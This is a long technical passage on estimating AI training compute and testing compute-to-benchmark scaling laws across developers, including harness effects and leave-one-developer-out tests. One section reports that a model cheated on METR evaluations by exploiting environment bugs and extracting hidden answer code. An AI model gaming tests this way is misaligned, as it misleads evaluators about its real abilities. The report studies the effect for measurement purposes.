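Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how this research organisation fills its database of AI models, works through the case of ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one V100 running for 2,500 days. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 1.25×10^14 FLOP per second. Assuming 30% utilisation,

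C = 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25×10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1×10^21 FLOP

The 30% is a guess. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, and 50% would raise the estimate to 1.35×10^22. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20% to 60%, which puts the estimate between 5.4×10^21 and 1.6×10^22. The peak speed is also partly a guess, because it depends on the number format. Chips typically run twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, so assuming the wrong format changes the estimate by a factor of two. For MedBERT, a small medical model whose developers did not report the format, Epoch AI puts the possible error at a factor of four.

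For Llama 3.1 405B, the two methods agree. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites a reported utilisation of 38% to 43% on Nvidia's H100s. Meta used 16,384 of these chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 3.8×10^25 FLOP would take 62 to 71 days. That is plausible, since Erben and colleagues say such runs usually last two to four months.

Utilisation in newer runs can fall well outside the usual range. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. An outsider who assumed 40% instead of 18% would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 2.2. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

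### How much an error in compute matters

The effect of an error in C on a predicted score depends on how steeply scores rise with compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits a scaling law to the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. In that fit, ten times the compute raises the log-odds of the score by 0.79. The table uses this slope to convert errors in compute into errors in score. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates Confident, Likely or Speculative, and the last three rows use the 90% intervals it attaches to those labels.

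| Compute overestimated by | Typical case | Error in log-odds | A correct forecast of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6ND against a detailed count | 0.02 | 51% |
| 2 times | Largest usual gap between the two methods | 0.24 | 56% |
| 3 times | Confident | 0.38 | 59% |
| 10 times | Likely | 0.79 | 69% |
| 31 times | Speculative | 1.18 | 76% |

GPT-4 is in the last group, because its estimate rests on second-hand reports of how long OpenAI trained it and on what hardware.

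Compute errors that are independent from one model to the next also make the fitted line too shallow, because they scatter the points along the compute axis. In Mertens and colleagues' data, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. With that spread, independent errors of the size that Epoch AI calls "Confident" would reduce the slope by about 9%, and errors of the "Likely" size would reduce it by about 29%.

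Errors shared by all of a developer's models are worse for a comparison between developers. If the outsider in the Beam example made the same mistake for every model from that team, the team would seem to have needed 2.2 times as much compute as it really did for the same results. A larger sample of its models would not reveal the mistake.

### Deciding what to count

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. The active count gives 1.3×10^24 FLOP. Using the total would give 4.1×10^25, 31 times as much, and would put the model above the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk.

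The hardware method doesn't require a choice of N, but mixture-of-experts models tend to use their chips less efficiently. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), utilisation averaged 35.7% for ordinary models and 22.0% for models with 32 experts. The 32-expert models typically needed 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as matched ordinary models. Applying the 35.7% rate to the 32-expert models would overestimate their compute by 62%.

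Many public models are fine-tuned versions of someone else's base model, and they are usually assigned the base model's compute. Mertens and colleagues found training-token counts for 211 base models, which account for 770 of the models on the leaderboard they used. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also uses the base model's pretraining compute, which gives many of its models the same value. Using the base model's compute is reasonable when fine-tuning is short, but the 770 models are then far from 770 independent data points. A held-out test has to keep all the descendants of one base model on the same side of the split. Otherwise, it partly tests whether a law can predict a model that was already in the fit.

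Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can also use substantial compute, and leaving it out can bias a comparison, so a record should list it separately. Epoch AI already keeps fine-tuning compute in its own column. For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass through the network to write an answer (about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters), one pass through a reference copy (about 2N) and the training update (about 6N). Each generated token therefore takes roughly 10N FLOP instead of the usual 6N.

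Merged models have no good single value for training compute. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They recommend counting only the compute of the largest model (10^25 FLOP) instead of the sum (10^26 FLOP), but they acknowledge that this could let developers hide compute. Regulators have to choose a number, but a scaling test can leave merged models out.

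### Models with undisclosed compute

Even developers who release their models' weights often leave out training details. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 such releases from 17 families. Developers gave the size of the training data for 37 of them, but only two releases met the full criterion for reporting the compute of the final run. Some reports that failed it gave GPU-hours or a compute budget without enough explanation. Newer releases weren't reliably better documented, as disclosure got worse in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and better in six. OLMo is one of the most open projects, but OLMo 3 didn't receive the credit for reporting final compute that OLMo 2 had. A team therefore can't fill gaps in a new model's record from its predecessor's report unless the developer states that the details still apply.

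Developers usually have information about their compute, even if nobody outside has seen it. Under European guidelines, providers should keep records of how they estimated their compute, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, its compute can be estimated from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses those curves to estimate the compute of a model from its scores. These estimates can help track the industry, but using them to test whether compute predicts scores is circular, because they already assume that it does. Epoch AI says that such analyses should exclude these estimates and provides a field for filtering them out.

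Another option is to use third-party estimates and check how much the results depend on them. Mertens and colleagues took N and D for 16 models, including large closed ones, from an independent website, LifeArchitect.AI, and described these figures as substantially uncertain. When they repeated the analysis on the other 793 models, compute was still the main source of progress in the best models. This supports their main result but can't confirm anything about the closed models.

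### Making scores comparable

Two scores on the same benchmark can mean different things. Multiple-choice scores, for example, may or may not include a correction for guessing, which subtracts the score a random guesser would get and rescales the rest. With four options, a raw score of 40% becomes

(0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 20%

The two versions differ by 0.98 in log-odds. At the slope above, mixing them up would change the result by as much as increasing compute about 17 times.

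The number of solved examples in the prompt can also differ. For MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, Mertens and colleagues combined leaderboard scores obtained with four examples and Epoch AI scores obtained with none, though they used this benchmark only as a secondary check. For MMLU-Pro, they added 87 models from the leaderboard of TIGER-Lab, which created the benchmark. That leaderboard includes some scores that developers reported themselves. Self-reported scores are likely to be too high because a developer can choose the prompt and settings that suit its model and need not publish its other attempts. Zhang, Jin and colleagues instead ran about 2,400 newer models through the same procedure as the older leaderboard, which takes a lot of work but removes differences in prompting and scoring from the comparison.

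Flawed test questions affect strong models most. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that solves 50% of the sound questions scores 47.5%, and its log-odds fall by only 0.1. A model that solves 99% scores 94%, and its log-odds fall from 4.6 to 2.8. This makes the best models look closer together than they are, and progress seems to slow near the top. A corrected version of the benchmark fixes this only if the team rescores every model on it.

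Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers appear in the training data. None of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined met their criterion for reporting this overlap, although some developers had checked selected benchmarks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues looked for inflated scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, and found no clear evidence of them among leading models. That result doesn't extend to older benchmarks, whose questions have been online for longer. Questions written after a model's training data ends are safer to use.

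### The same model under two harnesses

An evaluation harness is the prompts, tools, context handling and scoring code used to test a model. Changing the harness can affect a score more than moving from one generation of models to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions.

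In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. The scores also depend on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
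|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort. The gap between the harnesses is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, so no fixed correction can convert one harness's scores into the other's. The Provider Adapter's scores are also too close to 100% to be useful in a scaling law. The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% is 2.7 in log-odds, about the same as the difference between 50% and 93%, and the higher score came from the lower effort level.

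OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history became too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm that these features greatly affect results.

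Public comparisons quickly mixed the two harnesses. OpenAI's announcement of Astra gave the 99.9% score and presented the benchmark as saturated. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including its own, compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but in log-odds it is about a third of what the mixed comparison suggests.

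ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. OpenAI thinks evaluators should use the settings that match real use, and it is right when the goal is to predict what a deployed product will be able to do. The shared harness is the better default for a test across developers, because custom harnesses add each developer's engineering to the score and a law based on training compute can't account for it. The team needs to use the same harness for the models in the fit and the models held out, whichever harness it chooses.

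### When the model cheats

The scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated these attempts:

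| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a horizon of this length, so the interval became almost useless. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's abilities.

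Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible default, since the model did not do the task as set. But it can underestimate a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly. This makes comparisons between developers harder, because the error depends on how often each model cheats as well as on what it can do. METR thinks the prompt and the wording of the task affect how often a model cheats. A team should therefore report the rate of cheating alongside the score and calculate the result under at least two rules for scoring cheating. If a forecast passes under one rule and fails under another, the test is inconclusive.

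### Faults in the serving hardware

An outside evaluator usually reaches a closed model over the internet and doesn't control the machines that run it. Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

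One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share never rose above 0.18%. Another fault, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in code.

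The remaining fault came from mixed numerical precision. Claude calculates the probability of each next token in BF16, but the TPU compiler converted some of the operations to FP32. Different steps then gave different results for which token was most likely, and the system sometimes dropped the best one. Anthropic had added a workaround for this problem in December 2024. Its engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a separate compiler bug that sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether this bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

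Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. For example, if 16% of requests go to the wrong servers and accuracy there is 10 percentage points lower, the average score falls by 1.6 points. That is less than the standard error of roughly 2 points that chance alone produces on a 500-question test with a true score of 70%. Individual evaluators face a greater risk because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so the faults could affect almost all of one session.

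An evaluator can reduce this risk by spreading a test over several days and, where possible, over more than one cloud service. Asking the same set of questions each time would help show whether the service has changed. If two services give clearly different results for the same model version, the evaluator should leave the score out of the test until someone finds the reason.

### The minimum record and the exclusion rule

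Before a model enters a test, the team should complete a record for it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* is a useful starting point for compute, with fields for the type and number of chips, the utilisation, the confidence in the values and the date of the last change. A test of scores needs more:

| Part of the record | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, exact version, release date, base model |
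| Size and data | Active and total parameters, layers included in N, training tokens including repeats |
| Compute | Best estimate, low and high values, method, source, number format, compute after pretraining |
| Test | Benchmark version, prompt, number of examples, tools, reasoning effort, harness version |
| Scoring | Correction for guessing, rule for cheating, known flawed questions, evidence of contamination |
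| Run | Who ran it, dates, cloud service or hardware, number of repeats |

The team should set the exclusion rule before comparing predictions with scores. Otherwise, it can always find a reason to distrust the compute estimate of a model that missed its forecast. The team can base the rule on the test's tolerance. Suppose it accepts an error of 5 percentage points around a forecast of 50%, which is 0.20 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, an error of 1.8 times in C would use up the whole tolerance, so the team should exclude any model whose compute could be off by that much. Models with disclosed N and D pass easily. A hardware estimate passes if utilisation is known to lie between 30% and 50%, because a value in the middle of that range is off by at most a factor of 1.3. Epoch AI's Confident label is not enough on its own, because its interval extends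 to a factor of three.

The rule should also exclude merged models, scores from a different harness, and compute estimates derived from benchmark scores. If the law covers only training compute, the rule needs a provision for reasoning models, which use a lot of compute while answering. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of these models. When they added them back, compute explained less of the progress among the best models, though it was still the main cause.

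The team should publish the list of excluded models with the reason for each, then repeat the analysis with the doubtful ones included. Strict exclusion rules will mostly remove closed models, because their developers disclose the least. When the team publishes the result, it should name any developer whose models were all excluded, because the test provides no evidence about that developer.

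## Testing compute-to-benchmark predictions on other developers' models

Once compute and scores are on one scale, a team can test whether a law fitted to some developers' models also predicts another developer's scores. The two largest recent studies, both from February 2026, did not run this test. Mertens and colleagues measured how much developers differ at equal compute, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues checked whether curves fitted to older models hold for newer ones. Their results still show how large an error to expect when predicting a new developer's scores.

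### Leaving out one developer at a time

The team removes all of one developer's models, fits the scaling law to the remaining models and predicts the removed models' scores from compute. It then restores those models and repeats the process for every other developer. It records each error in log-odds, with its sign.

A developer's average prediction error estimates its developer effect, which is how far its models score above or below the level typical of other developers' models at equal compute. The spread around that average shows how much the developer's models differ from each other. The team should report both, because it can correct for the average error after seeing results from a few of the developer's models but can't correct for the spread.

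Each fine-tuned model should count as belonging to the developer that trained its base model. The team should fit the curve only to models released before the ones it predicts, or later progress will inform predictions of earlier scores. The team also has to choose the curve's floor, ceiling and time periods without looking at the held-out developer's results. A simple baseline is the average score of the other developers' recent models, ignoring compute.

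*Sloth* follows some of these rules when it tests one model family at a time. It treats a base model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families but removes both from the training data when it tests either. It also doesn't test Llama 2 if Llama 3 is in the training data. But it needs one model from the tested family to estimate how efficiently that family turns compute into performance, so it doesn't predict how models from a completely unknown developer will perform.

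### Why random splits are too easy

A random split puts models derived from the same base model in both the fitting data and the test data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025, and published a count of its most common base models. Of the roughly 2,700 models counted, 633 derive from Llama 3 8B. A random tenth of the data would contain about 63 of these, leaving about 570 in the fitting data. All 633 have the same recorded compute, so a flexible curve could predict the scores of the 63 well just by reproducing the average score of the other 570.

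*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that shows how much the split between training and test data can matter. They trained a small neural network on more than 56,000 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Its inputs were the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. On a random split, the network explained over 95% of the variance in scores. When they held out whole families on whole tasks, it explained 86%, so the unexplained share nearly tripled.

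Even the harder split gave the network a lot of help, because it could still use the held-out family's results on other tasks. Three of the only six families were closely related Google models with similar pretraining, so when one of them was held out, the training data still included two very similar families.

Newer studies that estimate a model's remaining scores from a small sample of results have found the same problem. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), predictions on most datasets were worse for a held-out family than in ordinary cross-validation, which holds out random models. On MMLU, the method chose the same benchmarks with or without the held-out family, so the extra error came from the new models themselves. The true increase in error for an unseen family is probably larger, because the study identified families by model name, which left fine-tuned members of the held-out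 family in the training data if their names didn't identify it. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), the best method still ranked first when the test held out one of five families, but its lead over some alternatives was no longer clear.

Related models also make results look more certain than they are. If the errors of m models from one developer have a correlation of ρ with each other, they contain as much information about the average error as

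m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 80 models and a correlation of 0.35, that is only 2.8. Adding more fine-tuned versions from the same developer hardly increases it. The 26 base models in Zhang, Jin and colleagues' count come from just five developers: Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. For a question about how developers differ, the 2,700 models therefore amount to five cases. A team should average the errors within each developer and calculate the uncertainty from the spread of those averages.

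### How much developers differ at equal compute

Mertens and colleagues analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. They corrected the MMLU-Pro scores for guessing and fitted

log-odds of score = β₀ + β·log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

There are three release periods, and all models released in the same period share a period effect. The model effect is whatever remains unexplained. Ten major developers each have their own effect. The other developers fall into three groups by the average compute of their models, and the group with the least compute is the reference.

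The slope β fitted to 809 models is 0.789, with a standard error of 0.192 clustered by developer. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 1.17, which is wide for a fit to that many models.

The team divided up the variance in scores by measuring how much adding each factor to the regression improved the fit, averaged over all possible orders of adding the factors.

| Factor | Share of variance in scores |
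|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% |
| Release period | about 7% |
| Developer | 14% |
| Model effects | 47% |

Among the 122 models from major developers, the share due to compute rises to 45% and that due to model effects falls to 36%. Across the paper's four samples, developers account for between 14% and 34%. These shares depend on which models are in the sample as well as on how much each factor matters. Compute varies enormously in this dataset. Even with the same slope, it would explain much less among models trained with similar amounts of compute.

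The slope also converts an effect into a compute factor:

compute factor = 10^(effect/0.789)

Microsoft's effect is 1.407, so its factor is 10^1.783, or about 61. A developer in the reference group would need about 61 times Microsoft's compute to reach the same score. The table gives the factors for all ten developers, with ranges calculated from the published standard errors and the slope fixed at 0.789.

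| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 62 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 | 2 to 22 |
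| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2 | 0.6 to 8 |

The results for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show much about how efficient these developers are. OpenAI, for example, could need anywhere from five times as much compute as the reference group to 1/550 as much.

The narrow ranges for Nvidia and Microsoft, by contrast, understate the uncertainty. Giving a developer its own effect forces its model effects to average zero. The standard method for grouping errors uses each developer's total, which is then also zero, so it captures no uncertainty in the developer's own average. The ranges therefore mainly reflect uncertainty about the slope and the reference group. They are widest for the three developers whose models used far more compute than the reference group, because an error in the slope matters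 more when the difference in compute is larger.

The slope is also uncertain. If Microsoft's effect stayed at 1.407, a slope of 1.17 would reduce its compute factor to 16, and a slope of 0.41 would raise it to more than 2,500. The way major developers were selected may also inflate their advantage, because most qualified partly by having a model that scored above 30%. Adding IBM, Mistral or Tencent to the list gave similar results.

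Models from the same developer differ almost as much as the developers do. After accounting for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of the model effects uses compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. The gap is 1.27 in log-odds, so two such models with the same compute could score 35% and 65%. On the mathematics benchmark MATH Level 5, the efficiency gap is 186-fold. Some of this spread must come from errors in the compute estimates and from fine-tuning for particular tasks.

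If the model effects follow a normal distribution, a 41-fold gap implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 log-odds. The average for a developer with only four models would then have a standard error of 0.25, which alone could make the developer's compute factor too high or too low by a factor of about four.

Relative to the first period, the period effects are 0.702 for the second and 0.692 for the third. A given score took about 7.5 times less compute in the third period than in the first, but all of that gain had appeared by the second. Someone who extended the early trend would have predicted a further improvement that the regression does not show.

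### How much of the frontier is due to compute

The paper's best-known claim is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The underlying figures are 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The team added up the estimated components of each model's score and calculated the share due to compute, so these figures are not shares of variance.

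That share depends on where the calculation starts, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. Both published figures are consistent with a starting point of about 10^18 FLOP. Starting at 10^21 FLOP would lower them to about 62% and 84%.

The difference between the two models avoids this problem. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. According to the regression, compute contributed 2.9, the release period 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while the model effects subtracted 1.3. On these figures, the increase in compute alone would have produced more than the whole rise.

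This conclusion assumes the same slope for models of every size. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.096 in the lower half and 0.467 in the upper half. The gap is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real, although it is based on few developers. Returns to compute may be lower for large models, or errors in the compute estimates may have flattened the upper slope. With a slope of 0.467, the same increase in compute contributes only 1.7.

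The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is also doubtful. The paper uses LifeArchitect.AI's estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP. This is about eight times the largest estimate that Epoch AI had published by September 2025, which was roughly 5×10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4×10^25, but that figure appears to come from benchmark scores, so using it to test benchmark predictions would be circular.

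A better check is to estimate training compute from the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. This gives about 9×10^25 FLOP for the low figures at 30% utilisation and about 7×10^26 for the high figures at 50%. Even 100,000 chips running at full BF16 speed for 165 days would have reached only 1.4×10^27, about a third of the figure in the paper. The next table shows what share of the total rise of 2.54 compute would account for under each estimate.

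| Compute for GPT-4.5 | Contribution at slope 0.789 | Contribution at slope 0.467 |
|---|---|---|
| 4×10^27 FLOP (the paper's figure) | 2.9 (115%) | 1.7 (68%) |
| 7×10^26 FLOP (high hardware estimate) | 2.3 (92%) | 1.4 (54%) |
| 9×10^25 FLOP (low hardware estimate) | 1.6 (64%) | 1.0 (38%) |

These figures are based on fixed slopes, but correcting the compute of several closed models would also change the slopes. Compute contributes a lot to the rise in every case, but it may account for less than half of it.

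Mertens and colleagues respond to such doubts by rerunning their analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI estimates. In that rerun, the best late model is DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%. Compute contributes 1.5 to the rise from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3, more than any other factor. The published table gives the total rise as 2.5, but the two models' scores imply 1.8, and the listed contributions add up to only 1.2.

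The rerun also seems to overstate the training compute of DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The paper gives 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation using the total number of parameters and the 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using only the active parameters gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, 18 times less. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP supports the lower value, because it doesn't include DeepSeek V3.

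With the lower value and the same slope, compute contributes about 0.5 of the 1.8, or just over a quarter, so the rerun no longer supports the claim that compute dominates the frontier. Overstating V3's compute would also make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, which may be why it comes last among the ten developers.

More recently, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so a law based on training compute alone would have predicted that GPT-5 would perform worse. The regression was not meant to cover reasoning models such as GPT-5, but the case still shows that a law from one period can fail to account for a change in how the leading developers improve their models.

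Compute predicts benchmark scores even less well below the frontier. Among the major developers, the least compute used to reach a score of 15% fell by a factor of 50, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress contributed 0.7 in log-odds, and differences between developers contributed 0.8. When small developers are included, the least compute used fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. Both factors depend on the most efficient model found so far, so they would tend to grow as developers released more models, even if typical efficiency stayed the same. They also exclude the compute used for any larger "teacher" model that helped train a small one.

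### From explaining scores to predicting a new developer

Mertens and colleagues' regression explains 53% of the variance in scores among developers already in their data, but 14 percentage points of that come from developer effects, which are unknown for a developer outside the data. They didn't leave out a developer and predict its scores.

Their results do allow a rough estimate of how such a test would turn out. The ten developer effects in the table have a standard deviation of 0.36 log-odds, and the model effects have one of about 0.5. For a single model from a new major developer, these combine to

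√(0.36² + 0.5²) = 0.62

An error of this size is equivalent to a sixfold difference in compute. If the law predicted a score of 50%, the 95% range for the actual score would be about 23% to 77%. This range assumes the slope and the average developer effect are exactly right. Some of the measured spread between developers is due to noisy estimates, so the real differences may be smaller.

Testing one of the new developer's models first would improve forecasts for its other models only modestly. In these data, about 35% of the combined variance comes from differences between developers, and the rest comes from differences between models of the same developer. If the first model scored 1 log-odds above its forecast, the best forecast for the next would rise by about 0.35 log-odds. The one-model correction in *Sloth* can work better because models in one family share most of their setup, while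 a developer may train several quite different families.

### Predicting the best score at each budget

Zhang, Jin and colleagues avoid part of this spread by asking what good fine-tuning can achieve with a given base model. They fit a curve that should lie above 98% of the fine-tuned models at each level of compute:

q(C) = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + b·log₁₀ C)))

Here y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. The team requires b to be at least zero, so the curve never falls as compute increases. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve reaches 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 83% on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

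The team chose the 98th percentile instead of the highest score because the highest score at any level of compute depends on how many models people have tried and on a few outliers. For example, one version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. A curve through the highest scores would follow that outlier.

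To fit the curve, the team uses a slightly smoothed version of the pinball loss. If r is the actual score minus the curve's value, the loss is

0.98r if the model is above the curve, and −0.02r if it is below

A model 10 percentage points above the curve adds 0.098 to the total, and a model 10 points below adds 0.002. Raising the curve slightly therefore reduces the total by 0.98 per unit for each model above the curve and increases it by 0.02 per unit for each model below. These changes cancel out when 2% of the models are above the curve.

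The team also reports the coverage error, which is the actual share of models at or below the curve minus 98%. If 40 of 1,000 new models are above the curve, coverage is 96% and the error is −2 percentage points, which means that twice as many models are above the curve as the 2% target allows. The error can never exceed +2 points, even for a useless curve that predicts 100% for every model. The pinball loss does penalise a curve that is too high, so the two measures should be used together.

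### Testing the curves on later models

The team divided the leaderboard's models into four periods: up to June 2024, the third and fourth quarters of 2024, and the first quarter of 2025. It fitted each curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. The table shows the averages for three such tests on six benchmarks.

| Curve | Pinball loss on the next period | Average size of coverage error |
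|---|---|---|
| One constant, ignoring compute | 0.0062 | 3.6 points |
| A constant for each range of compute | 0.0050 | 2.8 points |
| Flexible rising curve | 0.0049 | 2.4 points |
| S-shaped curve | 0.0049 | 2.2 points |

Predicting from compute lowers the pinball loss by about 21% compared with using a single constant. Most of this improvement comes from knowing roughly how much compute a model used, since separate constants for each compute range do almost as well as the smooth curves.

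The coverage error stayed within 2 points on four of the six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA (difficult science questions), BBH (hard language tasks) and MUSR (multi-step reasoning). On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many newer models scored above the curve, especially in the earliest test. The largest errors were at medium to high compute.

These tests show that the curves hold for later models, but many of those models share a base model with earlier ones. In the published count of base models, about 57% of the second period's models share a base with models in the first period. The corresponding share is 59% for the third period and 89% for the fourth. The team also tested only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the results provide little evidence about larger models.

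The same paper also estimates the 98th-percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters at the earliest and latest dates in its data, which run to March 2026. The estimate rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, one of the stable benchmarks. These results are compatible with a stable curve of score against compute, because developers now train small models on far more text, so a model of a given size uses more compute than before. Using parameter count as a substitute for compute would have shown much more drift.

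Stability also depends on the benchmark. On an older version of the leaderboard, scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA jumped between the first two periods. By the third period, more compute brought little or no gain on any benchmark except MMLU. The team suspects that the other benchmarks had become too old or had leaked into training data.

### New model families

Zhang, Jin and colleagues came closest to testing new developers with the roughly 2,400 models they evaluated themselves. They split the models released after the leaderboard closed into those built on base models already in the leaderboard data and those built on new ones, such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The old curves still lay above nearly all the best scores in both groups. The main exception was again MATH Level 5, where several models from new families scored well above the curve. That curve had moved up mostly at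 high compute, with little sign of a general rise among small models.

A new family often comes from a developer whose earlier models were in the fit, such as Alibaba or Google, which already had many models on the leaderboard. New families are also a small part of the evidence. The published breakdown of 1,346 newly evaluated models lists three new bases by name, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM3 3B, which account for 171 of the models. All three bases are small, so they provide no evidence about the high-compute end, where the mathematics curve moved.

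Checking that the old curve lies above most new scores is also a one-sided test, because a curve that is much too high would pass easily. In a small sample, a curve that is too low can pass too. Suppose 4% of a new developer's models would beat the curve on average, twice the intended rate. If 50 independent models are tested, the chance that none beats it is still 0.96^50, or 13%. Related models would make the test weaker still.

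A full leave-one-developer-out test would refit the curve without any descendants of one developer's base models, then measure the curve's coverage and pinball loss on that developer's models. For a developer with few models, predicting the average score and its spread would be more informative than predicting the top 2%.

### Checking for leaked questions

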